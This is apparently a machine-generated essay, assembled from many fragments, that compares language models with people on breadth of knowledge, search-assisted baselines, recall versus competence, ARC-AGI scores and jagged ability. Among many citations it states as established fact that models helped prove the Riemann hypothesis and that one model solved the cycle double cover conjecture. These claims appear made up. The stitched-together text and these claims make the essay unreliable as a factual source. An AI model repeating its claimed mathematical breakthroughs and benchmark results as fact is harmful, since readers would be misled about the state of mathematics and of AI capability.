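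Both papers measure variety within a topic, which is a different kind of breadth from the number of fields in which a model can answer. GPT-5 could discuss all 155 topics and still repeat itself on each. The comparison is also between one model and many web authors. A historian who wrote 200 short essays on the Berlin Wall would surely repeat a lot too, but nobody gave people the same task, so the results do not show that any individual writes with more variety than a model. The models tested date from 2022 to 2025, and current ones may do better.

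A model selects among sources before the reader sees any of them, and its selection is slanted. Wright and colleagues compared the models' English answers about eight countries with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The answers matched the English articles significantly better for five of the countries, and never matched the local ones better. Someone who can read both editions will find claims about those five countries that a chatbot would probably leave out.

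## People with search access as the baseline

The user of a search engine still does most of the work, so it makes sense to compare a language model with a person who has search access. Most people, including professionals, now look up unfamiliar facts when they need them. Goh, Gallo and colleagues tested doctors on difficult cases in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024) and let all of them use Google, the medical reference site UpToDate and anything else they normally relied on at work.

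A closed-book comparison doesn't let people look things up, so it partly measures a kind of memory they no longer need. For example, someone with a phone could find the founding years of most museums in Europe in a minute each, so an employer might not care that a model has memorised them all, even if that is impressive.

### Otto's notebook

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers defended a much stronger version of this idea in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook he always carries. He decides to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, finds the address in the notebook, and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is healthy, recalls the address and goes there too. Most people would agree that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers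 argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto also believed it before he checked the notebook, and the notebook is literally part of his mind.

If they are right, a closed-book exam removes part of Otto's memory before testing it, which would be like deleting some of a model's weights before asking it questions.

The main objection, from the philosophers Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, is that being connected to a mind does not make something part of it. Many people depend on glasses to read, just as Otto depends on his notebook, but nobody thinks the glasses do any reading.

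Most of the web is probably not part of anyone's mind, even if Otto's notebook is part of his. Clark and Chalmers point out that Otto always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily, trusts it automatically, and wrote each entry because he already accepted it. A web page about the heating value of coal coke fails the last condition for someone who has never seen it, and a careful reader would not trust it automatically either. Clark and Chalmers doubted that the internet would usually qualify, and their argument applies much better to a doctor's own notes than to a search engine.

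An employer choosing between a model and a researcher can ignore this dispute, because the choice depends on the work each can produce with their usual tools.

### Letting the model search too

The objection to this baseline is that it partly measures the search engine. If a person scores 15% from memory and 90% with Google, the second score depends as much on Google as on the person. It measures what the person can find out better than it measures what they know.

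Models can also use search engines. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) found that a smaller model with search did substantially better on short factual questions than a larger model without it. Giving search only to the person is a fair way to test how useful a model's memory is, since it compares remembering with looking up. But it is an odd way to find out whether the person or the model is more capable, because most chat products now include search.

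### Half an hour on someone else's science

GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, is the best-known test in which people had web access. Specialists wrote the questions to be "Google-proof". According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who had or were studying for a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting mistakes found afterwards. Highly skilled people from outside the field got 34%, despite having full web access and spending an average of more than 30 minutes per question.

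Each question has four options, so the 34% includes many lucky guesses. If a person can work out the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, their expected score is

k + (1 − k)/4.

The skilled outsiders' score of 34% implies a k of 12%, and the experts' 65% implies 53%. With half an hour of searching, the outsiders therefore solved roughly one question in eight.

This is strong evidence that search does not give a person expert knowledge of unfamiliar fields. A physicist can easily find pages about organic synthesis, but a hard question usually involves a case that no page covers, and answering it would take the physicist months of training.

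GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions, when the test came out. In November 2025, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 91.9% without search. That score is not directly comparable with the experts' 65% on the full set, because the Diamond questions are ones that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts missed. The model's lead over the non-experts is too large for this selection to matter much. In these three sciences, a model without search clearly beats skilled non-experts with web access.

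### Two hours with a browser

BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests searching more directly. Its 1,266 questions have short answers that are easy to check but very hard to find. A typical question gives vague clues about a school, such as a three-day event it held in 2002 and a graduation ceremony in 2003, and asks for its name.

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that people using only web search solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried. They could give up on a question only after spending at least two hours on it. The 11 models in the same paper also had search and scored between 51% and 77%. *K-BrowseComp* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) cites a score of 84.4% for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. Newer models may well do better.

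Part of the models' lead comes from memory. With no tools, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. Counting any correct attempt is generous, but the result means that a model could often name an obscure school without looking anything up. When the models did search, more than half of their queries on a related test came from their own guesses rather than from anything they had found.

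*LiveBrowseComp* therefore introduced 335 new questions, each of which depends on an obscure fact published in the previous 90 days. Without search, every model scored below 2%. With it, the comparison with people looked very different:

| | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp |
|---|---|---|
| People with search | 30% | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 with search | 72.1% | 43.2% |
| MiniMax M2.5 with search | 60.4% | 28.0% |

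GPT-5.4's lead over people fell from 42 points to 12, and MiniMax M2.5 fell slightly behind them. People found the two sets about equally hard, so the models probably did worse because they could no longer rely on information learned in training. This suggests that most of GPT-5.4's advantage in search came from that information. It still helps with ordinary questions, most of which are about things that happened more than 90 days ago.

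Lee and colleagues ran a smaller comparison on questions about Korea. Four native Korean speakers had one 30-minute attempt at each of 60 questions, using search engines but no language models. They solved nine, while GPT-5.5 solved 26 with a limit of ten searches per question. The gap was largest on the 30 questions that people had written, of which GPT-5.5 solved 15 and the Korean speakers solved one. A model had written the other 30, and the team had kept only questions that two smaller models got wrong. GPT-5.5 solved 11 of these and the Korean speakers solved eight.

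The people left many more questions unanswered. They gave seven wrong answers and ran out of time on 44 questions, whereas GPT-5.5 gave 24 wrong answers and declined ten questions. When they did answer, the people were right 56% of the time and GPT-5.5 was right 52% of the time. GPT-5.5 found far more answers, but they were only about as reliable as the people's.

### How trivia players search

Searching well requires some prior knowledge, as a game for trivia players illustrates. In *Cheater's Bowl*, He, Mao and Boyd-Graber (2022) invited 31 players to look up the answers to quiz bowl questions, a practice online quizzes forbid. The players had about four minutes per question and could search only Wikipedia. The team had removed questions that a simpler program could already answer.

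The players got 56.6% right, compared with 44.2% for IRRR, one of the best question-answering programs of the time. On a second set of questions, which people had written by linking Wikipedia pages, IRRR got 79% right and the players got 71%. Wanrong He and colleagues suspect that this method produced questions suited to straightforward searches.

The players' queries averaged 2.7 words and IRRR's averaged 12.8. One question was about a film director whose work had introduced the cheery song "High Hopes" and who had made another film that followed a presidential campaign. A player typed "high hopes song", which led to the film and then to its director, Frank Capra. IRRR's query was nearly the whole question, and it returned a page about the cultural impact of the Beatles.

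Players also gave up on bad leads. One player was asked about a country whose elite, known as "knez", were massacred in 1804, and first found pages about a common Slavic title. The player dropped that word, tried "dahije" instead, and found Serbia. At every step, IRRR had to use one of the pages it found, even if none was relevant. On a question about a Brazilian president, it picked a page about a Nigerian president and added the Nigerian president's name to its next search.

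About 16% of the players' queries contained a word that appeared neither in the question nor in anything they had read, while the programs never added such words. One player, asked about a molecule first observed in a superacid, used prior knowledge to search for the chemist George Olah, whose page contained the answer.

Unlike IRRR, today's models constantly search for names they have thought of themselves, which is partly why they do so well on BrowseComp. The players' advantage in 2022 was background knowledge that suggested what to search for, and a current model has more of that knowledge than any trivia player.

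### When search is enough

Whether search closes the gap depends mostly on whether the question contains the words needed to find its answer. For example, "How many people does US Steel employ?" includes the company's name, and the company publishes the number, so a person who knows nothing about steel can use search to answer it about as well as an expert.

*CIVI* (2026) tested ten models with search on 4,097 questions about civic information. Five people answered 150 of the same questions with a search engine and no time limit, and averaged 92.7%. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 77.3% on those 150. This is the clearest case of people with search beating models with search, although five people is a small group and stronger models have appeared since.

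Search helps much less in three situations. The question may describe something without naming it, as BrowseComp questions do. It may use ordinary words for something that specialists call by another name. A tenant, for example, might search for "old stain" instead of "wear and tear". Or the answer may not be on any page and the searcher has to derive it, as in GPQA. In each case, a person who already knows the field will do far better with the same search engine.

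Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2026), in *FrontierFinance*, found a similar pattern among AI systems that search. Their company's system met 80% of the essential requirements on easy financial questions, such as the one about US Steel, but only 37% on hard ones. One hard question requires identifying a new business partner of Nike's and piecing together that partner's sources of revenue from several companies' filings. Background knowledge could also cause mistakes, as models that went straight to a remembered web address instead of searching for the page hit far more broken links.

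The AA-Omniscience questions seem closer to the US Steel kind, since each has a short answer in a published source. The hypothetical specialist described earlier, who knows two topics well, would score about 14% from memory. To match Claude Fable 5.2's 79%, that person would have to find the answers to a share r of the remaining questions such that

0.14 + 0.86r = 0.79,

which makes r about 76%. That is plausible for a patient person, given the 92.7% on civic questions. Search could therefore erase the model's lead on the test that shows its breadth most clearly, but nobody has checked.

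### What looking things up costs

A specialist who spent five minutes on each of the 3,000 questions in the current version of AA-Omniscience would need 250 hours, or more than six weeks of full-time work.

| Time per question | Where the figure comes from | Hours for 3,000 questions | 40-hour weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 seconds | One copy of GPT-6 Astra at its medium setting, without search | 15 | 0.4 |
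| 5 minutes | Assumed time for a simple search | 250 | 6 |
| 30 minutes | Non-experts on GPQA | 1,500 | 38 |
| 2 hours | Minimum before giving up on BrowseComp | 6,000 | 150 |

At $30 an hour, the five-minute searches would cost $7,500. One copy of the model would finish about 17 times as fast, and a company could run a hundred copies at once to finish sooner. People can use search to fill gaps in their memory, but it slows them down. Someone with one question may not notice the delay, but it might keep someone with thousands of questions from starting at all.

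This makes the time limit one of the most important choices in any comparison. *VeriWeb* (2025), a set of long research tasks, takes its correct answers from people who had as long as they needed, so their score is close to 100% by definition. Five other people tried some of the tasks with a limit of 12 minutes, roughly the time an AI system takes, and did not complete any of them. On average, they got 47% of the way through the easiest tasks and 1% of the way through the hardest.

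### Giving people a model instead of a search engine

Several randomised trials have tested whether people who consult a language model do better than people who use ordinary search. The results are mixed, which is surprising given how much the models know.

*Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 90 people chose between pairs of cars. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length. Some participants had a conventional search engine and others a tool that ran on GPT-3.5. The GPT-3.5 group averaged 1.6 minutes per choice, compared with 3.4 for the search group, and on routine choices each group was right more than 90% of the time.

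The last choice included a Toyota, and the model tended to give its cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. Only 47% of the GPT-3.5 group chose correctly, compared with 93% of the search group. Nobody who received the wrong measurement asked about it again, even though it was oddly small for a large car, and the two groups rated their tools as equally reliable. In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues coloured the model's less confident numbers red. This raised accuracy on the difficult choice from 26% to more than 50%, because people went back and checked.

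#### When the model knew and the user did not benefit

In the largest medical trial, researchers at Oxford and elsewhere gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems, ranging from a cold to bleeding on the brain, and asked what was wrong and what to do. According to Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* (2026), GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ identified the conditions in 94.9% of cases when tested on their own. People who consulted those models identified relevant conditions in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group that used web searches, the National Health Service website or their own experience.

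The models had the necessary knowledge, but it often failed to reach users in conversation. The University of Oxford's announcement of the trial, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), reports that users often did not know what to tell the model, that small changes in wording produced very different answers, and that users struggled to separate good advice from bad when they got both. One user described a stiff neck, sensitivity to light and the "worst headache ever", and the model correctly recommended going to hospital. Another with the same condition described a "terrible" headache, and the model recommended lying down in a dark room.

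*Technology-supported self-triage decision making* reports a similar failure. People judged how urgently a set of patients needed care with 54.8% accuracy before consulting ChatGPT and 54.2% after. With Ada, an app that asks users about their symptoms, accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5%, likely because Ada's questions drew out details that people didn't think to give ChatGPT.

Doctors know which details matter, but they did not gain much either. Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors up to six cases based on real patients and graded their reasoning as well as their final diagnosis. The median score was 76% for doctors who could use GPT-4 and 74% for those with only their usual references, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, but the researchers had carefully refined its prompt, whereas the doctors had no training in using the model.

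In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026) removed that difference by making students enter a standard prompt and the whole case. The 34 students with GPT-4o got 77.5% of the diagnoses right, compared with 32.4% for the 34 who used Google and medical websites and 71.6% for the model alone. But the students with GPT-4o spent more than three and a half minutes longer on each case, and the model sometimes misled them. In the one case that GPT-4o usually got wrong, 73.5% of the students had the right diagnosis before they consulted it and only 52.9% did afterwards.

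The evidence is still thin, especially for doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviewed the research and found only one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis by physicians, the one by Goh and colleagues. The models in all these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details.

The control groups in these trials were people with search, a comparison that closed-book exams leave out. Doctors with their usual references scored 74%, against 92% for GPT-4 alone, and students with Google scored 32%, against 72% for GPT-4o alone. In both trials the model scored higher without looking anything up. But a person had already examined the patient, chosen the relevant findings and written them down, which is a large part of diagnosis. The results suggest that models answer well-described medical questions better than people with search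 do, and that describing the problem well is often the harder part for the public.

Most of the Oxford participants who used GPT-4o did not end up knowing what it could have told them, because they couldn't ask for it in the right way or recognise it when it appeared. This result also weakens the strong version of the case for letting people search, which treats having information within easy reach as the same as knowing it.

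### What a fair test would specify

In 2025 Kevin Wei and colleagues argued that many claims of superhuman performance rely on human baselines that are too weak or too poorly documented to support them. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, developers should report how many people took part in a human baseline, their qualifications, how they were recruited, how long they had, how they scored, and how their test differed from the model's. If there was no human baseline, developers should explain why one was infeasible or would not have been informative.

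A test of breadth would also need the same people to answer questions in every field, because using a different specialist for each one would measure the breadth of a team. People and models would each take the test with and without search. The organisers would record scores at several time limits, such as one minute, five minutes and half an hour, because the choice of limit can decide the result. They would pay people for correct answers and choose the questions without first checking which ones models get wrong.

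Nobody appears to have run such a test across dozens of fields. GPQA covers three sciences, *CIVI* covers one subject, and BrowseComp's questions were chosen to be hard to search for, so they are a poor sample of what people want to know. Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. Paying five capable generalists $50 an hour to each spend 250 hours on 3,000 questions would cost $62,500, an eighth of the prize pool for Humanity's Last Exam.

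## The argument that models have recall without matching competence

A critic could accept that a model would outscore humans on even a fair test of breadth and still deny that it is superhumanly capable. Recall means stating a stored fact when asked, while competence means using knowledge to complete tasks correctly and consistently, including unfamiliar tasks. On this view, models have superhuman recall, but their competence falls far short of it.

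### Knowing that, knowing how and learning quickly

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing that something is so from knowing how to do something. In a 1945 lecture, he imagined a strong chess player who teaches a weak one every rule and maxim he can think of. The weak player memorises them all, recites them on demand and still plays badly, because he cannot tell when to apply each one. One more maxim about when to apply the others would not help, since he would have to apply that one well too.

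The distinction between knowing facts and knowing how to do things is hard to apply to a system that does nearly everything in words. A model produces text both when it defines a sonnet and when it writes one, but only the sonnet itself is evidence that it can write one.

Psychologists separate crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and practised skills people build up over a lifetime, from fluid intelligence, which they use on unfamiliar problems. People who do well on tests of one tend to do well on tests of the other. Strange Loop Canon's 2024 essay *LLMs have special intelligence, not general, and that's plenty* argues that this is why we are impressed when someone quotes Cicero, but that we can't infer a model's fluid intelligence from its recall in the same way.

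François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, objected in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) to judging AI by its skill at particular tasks, because a developer can buy almost any skill with enough training data. Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. In simplified form, his formula averages

difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

over a range of tasks. The top of the fraction measures how far a task differs from what the system has already met. The bottom counts what the system knew beforehand and how much practice it needed. By this definition, someone who plays a new card game well after ten rounds is more intelligent than a program that needs ten million rounds to play equally well. Chen and colleagues' two chess masters would be equally skilled on this view, but the faster learner would be more intelligent.

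With these distinctions in place, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A high score on a knowledge test shows that a model has stored the relevant material.
2. Competence requires using that material reliably on new problems.
3. Models fail to do this where a person with the same knowledge would succeed.
4. So models' competence falls well short of their recall.

The first two premises are nearly true by definition, so the argument depends on the third. That premise is partly about people, whom researchers have tested much less often than models.

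### Facts that work in only one direction

The best-known failure of this kind is the reversal curse, which Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) described in *The Reversal Curse*. They invented celebrities, such as a composer called Uriah Hawthorne, and trained GPT-3 further on short statements about them. When the statements put the description before the name, the largest GPT-3 model could supply the name from the description 96.7% of the time. When the statements put the name first, the model never supplied the right name and gave it no higher a probability than a random one. Adding paraphrases, using a larger dataset and including other facts in both orders did not help.

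Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 with questions about real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. For the pairs it got right, the researchers then gave it the parent and asked for the child, and it succeeded only 33% of the time, even with ten tries at each question. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but failed when asked who her son was.

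Models easily reverse a fact when the sentence is in the prompt, so this failure comes from difficulty retrieving the fact from the weights rather than from a lack of elementary logic. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* supports this reading. GPT-5 answered 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reversed ones, a much smaller gap than GPT-4's, though GPT-4 was tested on different questions. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models. Letting models think before answering also narrowed the gap.

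The reversal curse is therefore a poor example of recall without competence, because it is mainly a failure of recall. People may not do much better. Language learners often recognise a foreign word that they cannot produce from its translation, and many people who have read the name Mary Lee Pfeiffer would not remember who she is if they saw the name on its own.

Models may also lack a single, unified version of each fact. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) studied training methods that hide words in a sentence and make the model fill them in. These methods largely removed the reversal curse on some sets of invented facts, but only if the training sometimes hid the word that the reversed question would ask for. Otherwise accuracy fell to zero. Inside the networks, a fact and its reverse looked no more closely related than two separate facts.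 The models seemed to have learned the reverse as a separate fact rather than as another way of stating the same one.

These were small models, and the analysis could not rule out a more complicated link between the two entries. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, changed only the training data and raised a billion-parameter model's score on reversals from near zero to 50%. The curse is evidently not the fixed limit of next-token predictors that many researchers had supposed it to be.

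### Defining a concept and then misusing it

A more direct test of the third premise is to ask a model to explain a concept and then use it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test, in which GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme. It then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked, recognised that the word didn't fit the scheme.

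Mancoridis and colleagues use such cases to question whether human exams are valid tests for models. An exam can test a concept with a few questions because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get the definition wrong and every poem wrong in the same way, so one question exposes the mistake. They call a set of such questions a keystone. Let f\* be the correct interpretation of a concept and H the set of interpretations that people actually hold. A set of questions S is a keystone if

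f in H, and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, together imply f = f\*,

and no smaller set would do. If models can hold interpretations outside H, they may answer every keystone question correctly and still have the concept wrong. The paper names this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages of Russian legend.

Seven models from 2024 and early 2025 defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and got 94.2% of the definitions right. When they then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, the reported failure rates were 55% for classifying examples, 40% for producing new examples and 40% for editing existing ones.

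The first figure is twice the models' actual error rate. Classification was a yes-or-no task, so the team doubled the rate to make random guessing score 100%. The models misclassified about 28% of the examples, which is still a lot for systems that had just given the right definition.

The argument lacks a human error rate for comparison, which matters because people also fail to apply what they know, as Ryle's weak chess player did. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that no informed person would make, and the rhyme is a convincing one. But some of the psychology questions asked whether a Reddit post showed a particular bias, and experts supplied the answers. A student who can define the sunk cost fallacy might well disagree with the experts about a real post.

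The team also had models judge their own examples in a separate conversation. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, while o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, did so less than 2% of the time. But DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, was among the worst at editing.

*KLEAR* (2026) separates knowing facts from applying them more cleanly than earlier work. It rewrote Korean test questions so that they required the same knowledge but more work to apply it. Failures to apply knowledge made up 33% to 47% of the errors on the original questions and 67% to 79% on the rewritten ones. On the most demanding questions, the eight models scored between 63% and 94% even when given the necessary facts, and explaining how to apply the facts helped all eight. The top score suggests that the gap between knowing facts and applying them varies a great deal from model to model.

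The gap also varies from task to task. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) examined whether models can use what they infer about people's minds. In a typical question from one test, a shopper picks up a sealed tin of crisps that have gone mouldy. A model may recognise that she cannot know about the mould and still predict that she will complain instead of paying. On that test, a Llama model identified what people knew 99.4% of the time but used this correctly only 27.5% of the time. On a second test the gaps were at most 8.5 points, and on a third, one model did better at the applied questions. Posing the questions differently closed part of the gap, which suggests that the models sometimes had an ability they did not use.

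### Games without instructions

Critics have long relied on ARC-AGI, a series of tests based on Chollet's definition, because it gives little advantage to a system that knows many facts. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games with no stated rules or goal. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and has to act to find out what the objects do and what counts as winning.

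Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the ARC-AGI-3 score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people need when they first play. A system gets 100% if it completes every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. Results depend on the harness, the software that passes information to the model and carries out its actions. Between moves, the standard harness keeps only the notes the model chooses to write, while the other harness also keeps the model's private reasoning.

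| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best at launch | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the November ones from ARC Prize's *Results* and a news report by Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*. Scores have also risen on the older grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. The winner of the 2025 contest scored 24%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), and GPT-6.2 Astra now scores 95.8%.

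Some of the early failures had little to do with reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a famous problem about networks, when it scored under 8% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced much of the trouble to memory. The model did far better once it could keep its reasoning and condense long conversations. A person who forgot their train of thought after every move would also do badly. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened, and plan with it. This raised Sol's score on the public games from 13% to 95% without changing its weights.

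GPT-6 Astra also learned the games with less practice than people. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median number of actions among those who finished each level. With its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. In one maze-like game with guards, Astra wrote a maze solver and then added separate programs for combat and moving patrols, although the 2024 essay had described models as unable to solve mazes.

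The result is still ambiguous by Chollet's formula, because although Astra needed little experience of each game, it had already had an enormous amount of training, which may have included many similar puzzles. ARC Prize does not consider the result proof of general intelligence, because the games are small and predictable and have fixed goals. However, it is very hard to maintain that a system can only repeat what it has stored when it learns unfamiliar games faster than a typical player.

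Comparisons between models on the same tests give critics better support. Beam was trained on a vast amount of text but scored only 23.5% on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch and far too small to store much general knowledge, scored 35.7% on a different set of puzzles from that test. Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. Evidently a model can have wide knowledge without much ability to solve new puzzles, and a model that lacks such knowledge can still solve some of them.

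Scores also depend on how people use a model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports 87% and 76% on the two tests with a compressed open-weight model that had no internet access. As the agents played, they kept files of the rules they had confirmed and the guesses they had rejected. Frieder attributes the scores to the combination of many such choices, so a low score may result from a poor set-up as easily as from an incapable model.

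Stored knowledge can even interfere with reasoning. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) gave three leading models of mid-2026 observations from an invented world in which force equals mass times velocity, so things stop when nobody pushes them. Only 6 of 15 attempts produced a well-organised theory from the observations. Gemini went back to Newton's law, force equals mass times acceleration, in four of its five attempts. GPT-5.5 found the right rules every time, but three of its write-ups were redundant and disorganised, which is a much less serious failure. A physics student might also slip back into Newton's law, though probably not so often after looking at the evidence.

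### Easy questions, asked more than once

Competence also requires consistency, and the best models are still measurably weak at it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people would find easy. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. A family's original question qualified only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries.

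The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, their average fell to 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Yet each model solved every family at least some of the time, so they had the ability but did not always use it.

Some of this drop occurs because small error rates compound. A system that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right 89% of the time and 16 in a row 61% of the time. A careful person who miscounted the mugs once in thirty tries would lose marks the same way. But the stricter score is more relevant for an automated process that repeats a step thousands of times unchecked.

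Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) found a far larger gap on 85 visual problems that require looking back and forth, such as counting tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5, the best of six models, scored 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. Newer models have come out since that test in July, so the gap may be smaller now.

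These visual failures show limits on what models can do, but they are weak evidence for the recall argument. Counting loops doesn't depend on knowing facts about them, so a model that miscounts is not failing to apply its knowledge. A physicist with poor eyesight might do badly on the same pictures and still be excellent at physics.

### A separate score for each ability

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, gives each of its ten domains a separate score out of ten, so readers can compare recall with other abilities.

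| Area | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-4 fits the critics' description well, with 8 out of 10 points for knowledge and none for reasoning about new problems. GPT-5 fits it much less well. Its total is 30 points higher, and only one of those points comes from knowledge, although at most two more were available there. The low marks for speed partly reflect tasks such as reacting to signals and moving a pointer, which have little to do with how fast a model reads or writes.

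The scores date from 2025. The ARC-AGI results suggest that the leading models would now do better on new problems, but the zero for storing long-term memories points to a more persistent weakness. A person who learns one of the ARC games on Monday will usually play it better on Friday. A model's weights do not change in ordinary use, so it starts again unless its harness saved notes or its developer trained it further.

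### Jagged ability

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, collects many of these complaints in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026). "Jagged" means that a model can be excellent at one task and surprisingly bad at another that seems similar. People who are good at one task are often good at similar ones; for example, someone who reads X-rays expertly can also count mugs.

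Mitchell gives the example of a school arithmetic problem in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 190, because small kiwis still count, and subtracting them gives 185. Researchers at Apple found that irrelevant details like this made several models do far worse. Human exams are designed for candidates who have not memorised much of the internet. Mitchell also suspects that many of the models' high scores reflect questions that were in the training data, and notes that GPT-4 did much worse on programming problems published after its training data ended.

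Defenders of the models can reply that models now fail less often and on different tasks. Humanity's First Exam started from questions that models had failed in May and June 2026, and by November the best models got nearly all of them right on a single try. The remaining failures are mostly in vision, not school arithmetic. Memorised questions also cannot explain GPT-6 Astra's results on unpublished physics problems.

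People can also be good at something and still perform unevenly on tasks related to it. In a classic experiment, chess masters remembered positions from real games far better than beginners did, but lost most of that advantage when the pieces were placed at random.

That comparison answers only part of Mitchell's complaint. We know from long experience how people's abilities vary, so an employer knows roughly what to expect from an accountant who writes well and cannot draw. A model's weak spots are harder to guess, and they change with each release. This unevenness makes a model harder to trust with unfamiliar work, even if its average performance is better than a person's.

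### Which version survives

Results from late 2026 show that models do more than recall what others have written. Models have helped prove conjectures that had been open for generations, including the Riemann hypothesis, and no existing text contained those proofs. In software, models could hardly have reached METR's time horizon of 27 hours by recall alone.

The weaker claim that a knowledge score is a poor guide to competence is easy to defend. Beam's ARC-AGI-2 score shows that a model can be trained on a vast amount of text and still have little ability to solve new puzzles, and *KLEAR* shows that models fail some questions even when they have the facts. Finding out whether a model with a high score on AA-Omniscience can advise a client or treat a patient requires a separate test.

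The claim about reliability also holds, but it matters more in some fields than in others. A very capable but slightly erratic model can work well in mathematics and software, because a proof checker or a test program can reject its bad attempts. On Humanity's First Exam, the five best models would score 100% if someone could pick out a correct attempt in each family, but 86% if every attempt had to be right. A lawyer's letter or a diagnosis has no such checker, so a person who knows much less may still be the safer choice if their mistakes are rarer or easier to foresee.

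## Whether broad knowledge leads to new discoveries

In a 2023 interview, Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, why models that had memorised nearly everything people know had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". Patel thought even a moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much would notice, for example, that two things cause the same symptom, and see a possible cure. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* reprints the question and reports Patel's view that nobody has given a good answer.

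The question depends on the assumptions that a person of ordinary intelligence with a huge memory would make discoveries, that models had made none, and that published knowledge contains many valuable connections nobody has noticed. If such connections are rare or very hard to recognise, even a person or model with broad knowledge would find few.

### A treatment hidden in two sets of papers

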